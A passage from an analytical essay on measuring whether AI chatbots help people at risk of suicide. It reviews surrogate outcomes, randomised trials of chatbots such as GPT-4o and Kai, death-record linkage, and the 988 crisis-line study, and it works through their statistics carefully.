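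Satisfaction can also improve without any change in suicidal thoughts. *Brief interventions for suicidal ideation in primary care* includes a trial by Grimholt's team in which patients had more contact with their general practitioners. After six months, 79% of these patients were satisfied with their treatment, compared with 51% of the control group, but the groups' scores for suicidal thoughts did not differ significantly.

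Low uptake also makes a useful programme's benefit hard to detect. Suppose skills training had cut the risk by a quarter among people who used it and had no effect on the 61% who didn't. If users and non-users had started with the same risk, the whole group's risk would have fallen by only about 10%, and the trial would have needed about 40,000 people per group instead of 5,600. A trial of a chatbot that many people ignore would have the same problem.

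Psychiatric News (2022) reported that Simon's team concluded that these low-intensity versions of care had no benefit over usual care, but not that health systems should stop trying to identify and help people at risk. SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* adds that every patient had access to specialist mental health services, and that the programmes might compare differently with usual care among people without that access. Many chatbot users may lack it. Still, a chatbot could easily teach the same four skills and send the same friendly reminders, and the number of sign-ups would give its developer no reason to suspect harm.

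### Suicidal thoughts as a stand-in for suicide

Many trials ask people about suicidal thoughts instead of counting deaths or attempts. People who have such thoughts are at higher risk of suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies covering 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. The odds of suicide were 3.4 times as high among people who had expressed suicidal thoughts as among those who had not.

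About 60% of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when someone assessed them earlier. Some had denied having them, while others may never have been asked directly or may have developed them later. Among people outside psychiatric care, the figure was 78%. Most people who do express suicidal thoughts don't die by suicide. In the studies that followed them, for nine years on average, only 1.7% did.

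Saulnier and colleagues analysed 269,374 suicide risk evaluations of veterans. Clinicians had recorded suicidal thoughts in 85% of the evaluations that were followed by suicide within a year, but also in 67% of the others. Veterans typically had a full evaluation because they had screened positive or a clinician was already concerned, so suicidal thoughts were common in the whole group. Across studies, McHugh and colleagues found that suicidal thoughts preceded a larger share of suicides when more of the people studied had such thoughts. The veterans' figure therefore doesn't mean that asking about suicidal thoughts would identify 85% of future suicides among ordinary chatbot users.

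These figures allow a rough estimate of how many suicides a treatment could prevent by removing suicidal thoughts. Suppose it removed them completely and lowered people's risk to that of people who had never expressed any. Then:

share of suicides prevented = share preceded by suicidal thoughts × (1 − 1 / relative risk)

With McHugh and colleagues' figures, this is 0.41 × (1 − 1/3.4), or about 29%. With the veterans' figures, where the risk was 2.8 times as high after an evaluation that recorded suicidal thoughts, it is 0.85 × (1 − 1/2.8), or about 55%. Both estimates are generous because both assume that the thoughts cause all of the extra risk. Illness, debt or loneliness may cause both the thoughts and the deaths, and would remain after the thoughts had gone.

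Trials are a better test of a surrogate endpoint, because it has to predict a treatment's effect on the outcome it stands in for. Homan and colleagues found that brief interventions reduced both repeat attempts and suicidal thoughts, with thoughts falling by 0.2 standard deviations. This is consistent with fewer thoughts leading to fewer attempts, but the team averaged the two effects separately, over different sets of trials, and didn't test whether the treatments that reduced thoughts most also prevented the most attempts.

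In a 2025 trial, Craig Bryan's team assigned 108 US military personnel and veterans either to brief cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to manage their emotions, or to a therapy that focuses on solving current problems (HealthDay, 2025). According to Epocrates, people in the first group made an average of 0.06 suicide attempts per year, compared with 0.18 in the second. Suicidal thoughts became less common in both groups, with no significant difference between them, so researchers who measured only thoughts would have missed the main benefit. However, a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a difference in thoughts of less than half a standard deviation, so brief cognitive behavioural therapy may have reduced suicidal thoughts a little more than the other therapy did.

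None of these trials shows that a treatment that reduces suicidal thoughts also reduces deaths. The trials that measured suicidal thoughts had too few deaths to tell, and the trials with the clearest effects on deaths did not test whether contact changed suicidal thoughts. Suicidal thoughts are therefore a risk marker but not a validated surrogate endpoint for death.

People may also stop reporting suicidal thoughts without having fewer of them. Saulnier and colleagues note that veterans may have hidden some risk factors out of shame or to avoid a stay in hospital.

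### Relieving suicidal thoughts for their own sake

Suicidal thoughts are painful in themselves, and most people who have them will not die by suicide. McHugh and colleagues are sceptical of using such thoughts to predict suicide, but still call them signs of significant distress that deserve careful assessment and treatment. If Ana spends three evenings a week thinking about suicide instead of six, her life has improved, even if her risk of suicide was always low and hasn't changed.

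This is a good reason to measure suicidal thoughts as an outcome in their own right. Doing so also makes trials far easier, because a trial needs only about 390 people per group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the size Homan and colleagues found. An AI provider could recruit that many volunteers and ask them about suicidal thoughts a month later. If the thoughts had eased, the provider could truthfully say that its chatbot relieved suffering, but not that it prevented suicide.

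Such a trial also couldn't show that the chatbot was safe. If self-harm were as common as in Simon's trial, and the chatbot increased it as much as the skills training appeared to, about 15 people in the chatbot group would harm themselves over 18 months, compared with 12 in the other group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

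## Studies that followed AI users for weeks or longer

Several research teams have recruited volunteers, had them talk to an AI, and questioned them again weeks or months later. The teams mostly asked about well-being, anxiety, depression and loneliness rather than suicidal thoughts. But many also recorded how people felt right after a conversation or what they thought of the AI, so their results can show whether an early measure like Ana's thumbs-up predicts how someone is doing later.

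### Personal advice and small talk

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran one of the largest of these studies in July 2025, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In it, 2,302 UK adults filled in questionnaires about their mood and health and chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of a 20-minute chat with GPT-4o. In eight versions, people discussed a personal problem within their chosen topic, and in the ninth they talked about a hobby or interest. The eight versions about personal problems differed in whether the researchers told the AI to emphasise safety, suggest concrete actions, or use the person's questionnaire answers.

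The group that chatted about hobbies was an active control, a comparison group that does a similar activity without the part being tested. Everyone spent 20 minutes with the same AI and answered the same questions about their well-being, so a difference between the groups should come from discussing a personal problem. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later, and dropout was similar across groups.

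Without the hobby group, the obvious conclusion would have been that GPT-4o gives good advice and that people benefit from taking it. Three-quarters of people followed the AI's advice. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, they answered a full point higher on a five-point scale than people who ignored it, and their well-being had improved more. The table shows what the hobby group adds to these results.

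| | Discussed a personal problem | Discussed a hobby |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the AI's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Followers' lead in saying the advice made them feel better | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Followers' lead in well-being gains, right after the chat | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Followers' lead in well-being gains, 2–3 weeks later | 0.11 | 0.17 |

(A "lead" compares followers with people in the same column who did not follow the advice. Well-being is a combined score from ten questionnaires.)

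The AI also made suggestions in the hobby chats, and people who followed them felt better by about as much as people who followed advice on their health, job or relationships. If Ana told the provider that she had followed the AI's advice and it had helped, she might be right. But her report can't show that advice about her problem made the difference, because people say the same after chatting about hobbies.

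Followers also had a lead immediately after the chat, before they'd had time to follow any advice, so some of that lead must come from what followers are like or how their conversations went. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better. Others may report both because they believe the researchers expect it.

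Comparing everyone in the two groups avoids this problem because people were assigned at random. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on well-being than the hobby group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). The researchers attribute at least part of this gap to a temporary lift from talking about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the difference was only 0.02, and the interval included zero. A provider that judged the conversations by how people felt at the end would have preferred hobby talk, although its advantage did not last.

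Between the first session and the follow-up, about 6 to 8% of participants in every group, including the hobby group, moved from below to above the cut-off for likely depression or anxiety. Without the hobby group for comparison, a journalist could have raised a false alarm by reporting that one in fourteen people became depressed or anxious after taking advice from an AI.

People who said straight after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had done so. But following the advice brought no more benefit than following a suggestion about a hobby, so intention was a poor proxy for whether the advice helped. Letting the AI use people's questionnaire answers raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also slightly improved well-being at follow-up compared with the impersonal versions, but not compared with the hobby chat.

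People's willingness to follow the AI's advice is a reason for caution. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had done what the AI suggested. The study can't show what happens when such advice is bad, because a second model screened every reply and replaced the harmful ones. A manual check suggested that 0.09% of replies were potentially harmful and that, without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one.

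The study also had no group without an AI conversation, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Well-being in both groups returned to roughly its starting level, which suggests that neither conversation had much lasting effect. But some participants might have got worse without one.

### A month of daily conversations

A twenty-minute conversation may be too short to change how someone feels weeks later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal calculations to make it more or less relationship-seeking. At one extreme it joked, claimed to have feelings and took an interest in the user as a friend might, and at the other it was cold and formal.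 They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics, which served as the active control.

People felt about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale after talking to the relationship-seeking versions than after talking to the relationship-avoiding ones. This advantage shrank over the month. By the end, the two groups' emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a very small effect. Their social health did not differ significantly either.

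Early and late results also differed when the study compared conversation topics. In the first session, people found emotional conversations more likeable and engaging than political ones. After four weeks, the people who'd had emotional conversations were in slightly worse emotional health than those who'd had political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether the emotional conversations had caused harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The emotional group was doing about as well as these people, while the political group was doing better. This comparison is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned between the two studies, but it suggests that the emotional group missed a benefit of talking about something else, rather than being harmed by talking about their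 feelings.

Ratings of helpfulness matched the later results better than ratings of likeability did. Participants did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the others, and those versions did not improve their health. Over the month, they rated emotional conversations 4.3 points out of 100 less helpful than political ones, and emotional conversations had the slightly worse outcome. Giving the AI a memory of earlier chats affected neither helpfulness ratings nor health. Three comparisons from one study are far too few to validate a surrogate endpoint, but a provider that can ask only one question might do better to ask whether the conversation was helpful than whether the user liked the AI.

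Wanting to come back was a much worse guide to whether the AI had helped. People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship, even though their health had not improved. Across the study, 23% of participants became more attached to the AI while enjoying it less.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes a four-week study that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two kinds of voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Shi and colleagues' figures on whom people would confide in probably come from the same participants.

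On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Because everyone used ChatGPT, there was no comparison group, and the study can't show that ChatGPT caused either change.

Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Minutes of use are among the easiest things for a company to count, but treating them as a sign of benefit would have been misleading here. The researchers did not decide how long each person talked, though, so the extra use may not have caused the worse outcomes. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week will probably talk to the chatbot more and also be lonelier in the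 fourth, whatever the chatbot does.

People's feelings about an AI can also change because they keep using it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. Changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed came mostly from repeated use, and less from whether it had information about the user. A provider that added memory to its model and saw these ratings change over a week could easily overestimate the memory's effect.

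Observational studies can last longer because nobody has to keep volunteers to a schedule. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland used two years of Reddit posts to study people who had taken up AI companions. These users came to write more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts than similar people did, although users the researchers interviewed also described being comforted. This pattern could arise because companions gave brief relief but did harm over time, or because people turned to them when their lives were getting worse. Matching users on their earlier posts can't fully separate these explanations, because a bereavement or break-up may come just before someone downloads the app.

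### A trial that found lasting gains

The best long-term results so far come from Israel, where Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues tested a chatbot called Kai on 995 university students who reported psychological distress (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, 2026). They randomly assigned 336 students to use Kai for 12 weeks, 331 to weekly group therapy and 328 to a waiting list. Kai works through messaging apps and combines open conversation with daily check-ins and exercises from established therapies.

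After 12 weeks, the Kai group scored 2.15 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than the waiting list, after adjustment, and 2.17 points lower than the therapy group. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that these differences were still 2.08 and 1.65 points three months later. The Kai group's depression scores were also lower than the waiting list's, by 1.99 points at 12 weeks and 1.79 points three months later. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups. In this trial, the results at the end of treatment were a good guide to the results three months later. But this is easier than predicting a person's later health from a thumbs-up, because both sets of results came from the same questionnaire.

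The companion paper *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) shows where the difference in anxiety came from. It reports average scores for 977 students under the same trial registration.

| Average anxiety score | Start | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
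| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |

Kai users improved by 0.91 points in the first 12 weeks and the waiting list group got worse by 1.16, so more than half of the difference comes from the waiting list group's decline. The therapy group got worse by the same amount, probably because life became harder for all the students, who were living through a period of national stress and regional instability. People told to wait may also put off looking for other help, which would make any treatment look better by comparison, but that wouldn't explain the decline in the therapy group, who didn't have to wait. If life did become harder for all the students, a before-and-after study would have underestimated Kai's benefit by more than half. Such studies usually overestimate the benefit because of regression to the mean.

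Satisfaction ratings would have been almost useless for choosing between the programmes, because they were nearly the same for both while the effects on anxiety were quite different. Of the students in group therapy, 91.1% said the sessions were helpful and 87.7% said they had learned new coping strategies, though their anxiety rose as much as the waiting-list group's. Of Kai's users, 92.4% called the conversations supportive and non-judgmental, and 90.6% said they had learned new strategies. The therapy students may still have been right that the sessions helped, because after 12 weeks they did better than the waiting-list group on depression and well-being.

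The researchers also asked about the therapeutic alliance, the bond a patient feels with a therapist. Students who felt a stronger bond with Kai used it more, and those who used it more improved more. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that students rated Kai about as warm and professional as the human therapists. The bond was therefore related to improvement among Kai's users, but it didn't predict which programme would do more for anxiety. The trial's registry entry, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (ISRCTN, 2025), schedules this question for the end of the 12 weeks, so students who already felt better by then may have given Kai warmer ratings.

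There are several reasons to want another team to repeat the trial. Dolan identifies the lead researcher, Anat Shoshani, as chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes the chatbot. The team registered the trial on 12 May 2025, about six weeks after the start date given in the paper. The registry lists substance use as a primary outcome, but the paper's abstract doesn't mention it. Only 64.4% of the 977 students answered at the three-month follow-up. The share was similar in all three groups, but the students who stopped answering may still have been doing worse in one group than in another.

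Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Washington Times (2026) that it isn't clear whether the change in scores means that people feel less anxious or depressed. An average change of two points could consist of changes too small to notice. However, among students who started above the usual cut-off for anxiety, 56.5% of Kai's users were below it after 12 weeks, compared with 7.3% of those on the waiting list. Some of Kai's users may only have moved from just above the cut-off to just below it, but with a gap this large, probably more than a few felt a difference.

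Kai users also became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. This could be good if they no longer needed it, or harmful if feeling somewhat better kept them from treatment that would help more.

### Why the results differ

The four main studies differ in so many ways that no single explanation can account for their results.

| Study | AI and participants | Compared with | Time with the AI | Result at the last follow-up |
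|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | General chatbot, general public | Hobby chat | 20 minutes | No difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | General model made warmer or colder, general public | Colder versions; political talk | About 2 to 3 hours | No benefit from warmth; emotional talk slightly worse than political |
| Fang and colleagues | General chatbot, adult volunteers | Other ways of using it | About 2.5 hours | More loneliness among heavier users |
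| Shoshani and colleagues | Purpose-built chatbot, distressed students | Waiting list; group therapy | About 16 hours | Less anxiety and depression than on the waiting list |

The measured effect of the same treatment can depend on the comparison group. Suppose anxious people improve by 2 points over a month whatever happens, regular friendly conversation adds 1 point, and advice about their problem adds another 0.5. A before-and-after study of people who get advice will show an improvement of 3.5 points. A trial that compares them with people on a waiting list will show a benefit of 1.5 points, and one that compares them with people who chat about hobbies will show 0.5. All three figures are correct, but a health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot needs the second, and a developer deciding whether the chatbot should give advice needs the third.

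The student trial therefore looks better than Luettgau and colleagues' study partly because it compared Kai with a waiting list. That can't be the only reason, because Kai also reduced anxiety more than group therapy did. But the group therapy didn't reduce anxiety in this trial, so it was a weak comparison. Its groups had about 20 members and met once a week, while students could message Kai whenever they felt anxious.

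The students also had more room to improve because they had to score above a threshold for anxiety or depression to join. Many people in the general public have few symptoms, and someone who starts with an anxiety score of 1 can't improve by 2 points.

Students in the Kai trial also spent almost 50 times as long with the AI as Luettgau and colleagues' participants did. Students who sent more messages improved more, whereas Fang and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier. More practice may help with structured exercises but not with open conversation. But neither team assigned the amount of use at random, so students may have kept using Kai because it was helping.

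Other evidence on purpose-built chatbots is mixed. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that a chatbot from Dartmouth College reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating more than a waiting list did. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a less encouraging trial of another chatbot, Wysa, among patients waiting for talking therapy in London. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by 2.62 points on average with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The trial randomised only 76 people and lost 30 of them. If the remaining 46 were split two to one between the groups, the margin of error on the difference is about three points. Wysa could therefore have helped as much as Kai did without the trial detecting it.

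*Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems*, by He, Yang and colleagues (2023), combines 32 randomised trials with 6,089 participants. At the end of treatment, people who had used a conversational program were better off by 0.29 standard deviations on both depression and anxiety. At later follow-ups, the benefit was 0.16 for depression (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.26) and 0.08 for anxiety (−0.04 to 0.20). The anxiety result and most other long-term effects weren't statistically significant.

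The long-term effect on depression in the review was smaller but still significant, and the interval for anxiety leaves room for a modest benefit. Some later papers understate these results. For example, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites the review as finding no significant long-term effects on depression or anxiety. The review does show that a result at the end of treatment tends to overstate what remains later. This is somewhat uncertain, because 17 of the 32 trials had no follow-up, so the early and late averages come from different sets of trials.

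The review searched for trials only up to May 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and it included animated characters and virtual reality as well as text chatbots. It also combined 14 trials that used waiting lists or assessment alone with 18 that gave the comparison group information or another treatment. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, criticise earlier reviews for mixing comparison groups in this way. An average over these different trials answers neither the health service's question nor the developer's.

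A trial could separate some of these explanations by randomly assigning distressed people to a purpose-built chatbot, a general one, a hobby chat or a waiting list, with the same recommended amount of use. If the purpose-built chatbot beat the hobby chat after three months, its exercises or advice would probably be the reason. If both beat the waiting list by the same amount, regular conversation would be enough to explain the benefit.

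### People in crisis and newer models

Almost nobody in these studies was in Ana's situation. The student trial excluded anyone who had active suicidal thoughts, was in a psychiatric crisis, or was already receiving therapy or psychiatric medication. Luettgau and colleagues chose a single, structured chat with members of the general public partly for ethical and safety reasons. These choices protect volunteers, but the results can't simply be applied to a suicidal user. Simon's team showed that a trial can include people with frequent suicidal thoughts, at least when they keep their usual care.

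The safety results therefore provide little evidence about rare harms. ReachMD reports that the student trial had no serious adverse events. When a study observes no events, a statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate at 3 divided by the number of people. If none of 336 Kai users had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%. At that rate, about 9,000 in a million similar users would have one.

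Kai also flagged signs of acute distress for licensed clinicians, who could contact the student directly. The trial tested Kai with this human help, so a company that copied the conversations but left out the clinicians couldn't assume the same result. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* quotes the investigators as calling such systems "likely best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool."

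Nearly all the outcomes are self-reported. Participants knew whether they were using an AI or waiting for one, and those who hoped it would work may have given more favourable answers. Kai also sent students weekly summaries of how their symptoms were changing, which could have influenced what they reported. Kirk and colleagues included a behavioural test, in which 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI at the end of the study, but this measured attachment rather than health. Medical appointments, sleep records or interviews by clinicians who didn't know which group a person was in would be better evidence of how people were doing.

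Luettgau and colleagues used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. A newer model may give better advice, or be more persuasive when its advice is bad, so GPT-4o's rate of harmful replies is now mostly of historical interest. The finding that people feel better after following suggestions about a hobby is more likely to hold for newer models, because it depends less on which model gave the suggestions.

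Kirk and colleagues' approach may also stay useful longer than a test of one company's chatbot. They varied how relationship-seeking a model was, then measured the same trait in 100 other models and placed the typical 2025 release on their scale. Researchers could place a newer model on that scale to get some idea of how its relationship-seeking might affect users before anyone had used it for a month.

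## Death records and population comparisons

The studies of AI users relied on volunteers who answered questionnaires, so they provide little information about anyone who died. Governments register nearly every death, including those of people who would never have answered a check-in. Researchers use these registers to look up the members of a particular group, such as people who called a crisis line, or to compare death rates in a whole population before and after a new service starts.

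### Looking people up

Researchers call the first method record linkage. In the United States, they can send a list of people to the National Death Index, a central database of death records from every state since 1979. According to the National Center for Health Statistics' *Preparing Your Records* (2024), each entry needs one of three combinations: a first and last name with a Social Security number, a first and last name with a month and year of birth, or a Social Security number with a full date of birth and sex.

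Ana's chatbot account might contain only an email address and a nickname. Even if the provider asks for her name and birthday when she signs up, she can enter false ones, and someone who wants to talk about suicide in private has a reason to do so.

The National Center for Health Statistics (2026) also describes how it linked its own health surveys to the index. It first looked for pairs of records with the same Social Security number and checked them against names and dates of birth. It then compared records detail by detail, adding points when a detail agreed and usually subtracting them when it didn't. If *m* is the chance that two records of the same person agree on a detail, and *u* the chance that records of two different people do, then:

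points for agreeing = log₂(*m* / *u*)

points for disagreeing = log₂((1 − *m*) / (1 − *u*))

Suppose the month of birth agrees in 98% of true pairs and, by chance, in 8% of mismatched pairs. Agreement then adds 3.6 points to a pair's score, and disagreement subtracts 5.5. Agreement on a rare surname adds more than agreement on a common one, because different people seldom share a rare surname.

The probability that a pair with a given total is a real match also depends on how many of the candidate pairs are real matches. In the Center's example, 20,000 out of a million pairs are real matches, so the odds start at 1 to 49. A total of 8.4 points multiplies those odds by about 340, which makes them 6.9 to 1, a probability of 87%. The Center accepted pairs above 85.5%, so this pair would just pass. A lower cut-off finds more deaths but also assigns more deaths to people who are alive. The Center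 estimated that 0.09% of its links were wrong and that it missed 1.48% of the true links.

A provider without Social Security numbers would match people to death records less accurately. Williams, Demitrack and Fries (1992), in *The accuracy of the National Death Index*, tried various combinations of other details and correctly identified 83 to 92% of the dead and 92 to 99% of the living. Even at 99%, the search would match 1,000 of every 100,000 living people to somebody else's death, though most of those deaths would not be suicides.

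Records can be matched using fewer personal details when both files already record the death. Hoffmire, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing national data systems to understand circumstances surrounding veteran suicide*, matched 89% of 24,685 veterans' death records to a second database without using full names. But they could use the date and cause of death, which a provider trying to find out whether Ana has died doesn't have.

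The index also leaves out deaths outside the United States and its territories, a serious gap for a chatbot with users all over the world. *Early mortality experience in a large military cohort* (Hooper, Gackstetter and colleagues, 2010) reported that deaths took 12 to 24 months to appear in the index. The Social Security Administration updates its death file monthly, and *Accuracy and completeness of mortality data in the Department of Veterans Affairs* (Sohn, Arnold and colleagues, 2006) found that the file contained 92.1% of the deaths in the index. However, the file gives the date of death but not the cause.

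A provider that misses some deaths can still compare two models accurately. If one model has 300 suicides per 100,000 users and another has 240, and linkage to death records misses a tenth of each, the provider will count 270 and 216. The second figure is still 20% lower. But if the first model's users hide their real names more often, linkage will miss a larger share of their deaths, and the first model will look safer than it is.

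Officials also record some suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent. Meda, Angelozzi and colleagues (2025), in *How many people die by suicide each year?*, estimated under-reporting at 17.9% worldwide and 11.5% in high-income countries. They found that misclassification was more likely for women and for the youngest and oldest people. Recording practices can also change. In England the share of coroners' verdicts of accidental death doubled between about 1990 and 2005 while suicide verdicts fell, according to *Hidden suicides*. A researcher who counted only recorded suicides in those years could have mistaken a change in recording for the effect of a prevention programme. Counting suicides and undetermined deaths together, as Hoffmire and colleagues did, removes part of this problem.

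### Deaths after a crisis-line call

In *Suicide mortality and related behavior following calls to the Veterans Crisis Line*, Hannemann, Katz and colleagues followed 158,927 patients of the US veterans' health system for a year after their first call between 2010 and 2015. They could include only callers whose identity the line had recorded. They report annualised suicide rates, meaning the number of deaths there would be in a year if deaths continued at that period's pace. The first column of figures in the table is theirs, and the other two are approximate calculations from it.

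| Time since the call | Annualised rate per 100,000, from the call to the end of the period | Deaths per 100,000 callers in this period | Annualised rate in this period alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 797 | 66 | 797 |
| Months 2 and 3 | 520 | 64 | about 380 |
| Months 4 to 6 | 387 | 64 | about 250 |
| Months 7 to 12 | 298 | 104 | about 210 |

About 44% of the year's suicides occurred in the first three months, and more than a fifth in the first month. A service that can make only a few follow-up calls should therefore make them early.

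The table can't show whether the call helped. Hoffmire and colleagues give a suicide rate of 41.5 per 100,000 in 2021 for veterans who used the same health system, about a seventh of the callers' rate over a year. People call a crisis line because they are in danger, so this is confounding by indication again, and the callers' higher rate is not evidence that calling increased their risk.

To tell whether the call reduced or increased deaths, we would need to compare the first month's 66 deaths per 100,000 with the rate that would have occurred without the call. The fall in the rate over the year doesn't show that the call helped, because regression to the mean would produce some fall anyway, and because some of the people at highest risk die early, leaving a lower-risk group.

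Statistical adjustment can remove some of the distortion. The line's responders rate each caller's risk, and *Relationship between Veterans Crisis Line risk rating and subsequent suicidal self-directed violence* (2023) found that callers rated at high or moderate risk had four times the odds of a suicide attempt or suicide over the next year. If responders send emergency help mainly to callers they rate as high risk, a simple comparison would make that help appear to cause deaths. Comparing only callers with the same rating would be fairer, but responders may still send help to one caller and not another with the same rating because they heard something alarming in the first caller's voice.

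An AI provider that linked its flagged users to death records would probably get a similar table. Critics could misread the high early death rate as evidence of harm, and the provider could misread the later fall as evidence of benefit.

### The 988 study

A national comparison doesn't require anyone to identify callers. In July 2022 the United States replaced its ten-digit crisis number with 988 and spent more than $1.5 billion expanding the service. In April 2026 Vishal Patel and two colleagues published a research letter in the medical journal JAMA on suicide deaths after the change. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes the letter in detail.

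The researchers built a forecast using death records from January 1999 until the launch of 988. Their model predicts deaths from the numbers in preceding periods, the usual seasonal pattern and the longer trend. They extended the forecast to December 2024 to estimate how many suicides there would have been without 988. For people aged 15 to 34, the forecast was 39,901 suicides and the actual number was 35,529, which is 4,372 (11.0%) fewer.

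The 95% confidence interval is 3,395 to 5,349 fewer deaths. It accounts for ordinary variation around the old pattern, but not for the possibility that the pattern would have changed anyway.

The forecast does not seem to have relied on a steep further rise. With roughly 89 million Americans in this age group, the forecast equals about 18 suicides per 100,000 a year. Harvard University's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) gives a rate of nearly 18 in 2022, up from about 11 in 2010, and about 15 after the launch. So most of the gap between forecast and recorded deaths is a real fall from the 2022 level. But 2022 came at the end of a long rise and a pandemic, and a country measured at its worst may improve for the same reasons Ana does after a terrible night. The researchers repeated the forecast without the pandemic years and still found fewer deaths than expected. This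 makes a return to the pre-pandemic level a less likely explanation, though the new forecast still assumes the earlier pattern would have continued.

Patel told Harvard that the team first saw a slight effect across all ages, then found the larger fall when they broke the data down. Looking at several groups and reporting the most striking one tends to exaggerate an effect, and the confidence interval doesn't correct for this. But uptake of 988 was highest among people under 30, so researchers had good reason to look for an effect among young people.

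| Group | Change in monthly calls answered | Suicides below forecast (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 15 to 34, whole country | – | 11.0% (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states with the largest rise in calls | +146.2% | 18.2% (15.2 to 21.1) |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states with the smallest rise | +23.6% | 10.6% (7.9 to 13.2) |
| Ages 65 and over, whole country | – | 4.5% (1.8 to 7.1) |

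The difference of 7.6 percentage points between the two groups of states is the best evidence that the line itself mattered. If the errors in the two forecasts are independent, the interval for that difference runs from about 3.6 to 11.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

But suicides also fell 10.6% below forecast in states where calls rose by less than a quarter, almost as much as in the country as a whole. Extending a straight line through the two groups puts a state with no rise in calls about 9% below forecast, so something other than the growth in calls must account for most of the national gap. 988 could still explain part of the remainder, because the call figures leave out texts and chats, and callers in any state may have reached a better-staffed line. The 7.6 points are the part of the gap that varies with uptake, and the true effect of 988 could be larger or smaller.

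The states in the middle also fit the theory poorly. If more calls steadily meant fewer deaths, their fall in deaths should have been between those of the high-uptake and low-uptake states. Suppose the ten high-uptake states accounted for 15% of the country's expected deaths and the ten low-uptake states for 20%. For the national figure to be 11.0%, deaths in the remaining states must have been about 9.5% below forecast, a smaller fall than in the low-uptake states. This assumes that the separate forecasts add up to the national one, which they may not do exactly.

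### Checks and rival explanations

The researchers looked at people over 65 because they use 988 less. One would expect a smaller fall in that group if the line worked. But if older people hardly use it, the 4.5% fall in their suicides suggests that suicide was falling for other reasons too, or that the forecasts were somewhat high.

There was no similar fall in suicides among young people in England, where the national crisis line didn't change in this period. This makes a cause common to both countries, such as the end of the pandemic, less likely, unless it affected them differently. It doesn't rule out causes specific to the United States. Cancer deaths didn't change significantly, so a general fall in deaths or a fault in the records is unlikely. But most of the things that affect suicide wouldn't affect cancer deaths, so this comparison can't rule them out.

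Many of those things changed at about the same time. Volume rose by 40% from 2022 at mobile crisis teams and more than doubled at crisis stabilisation centres, according to a survey of state agencies in KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher, points out in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that states with higher uptake may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally. That investment could produce the 7.6-point difference even if the line had no effect.

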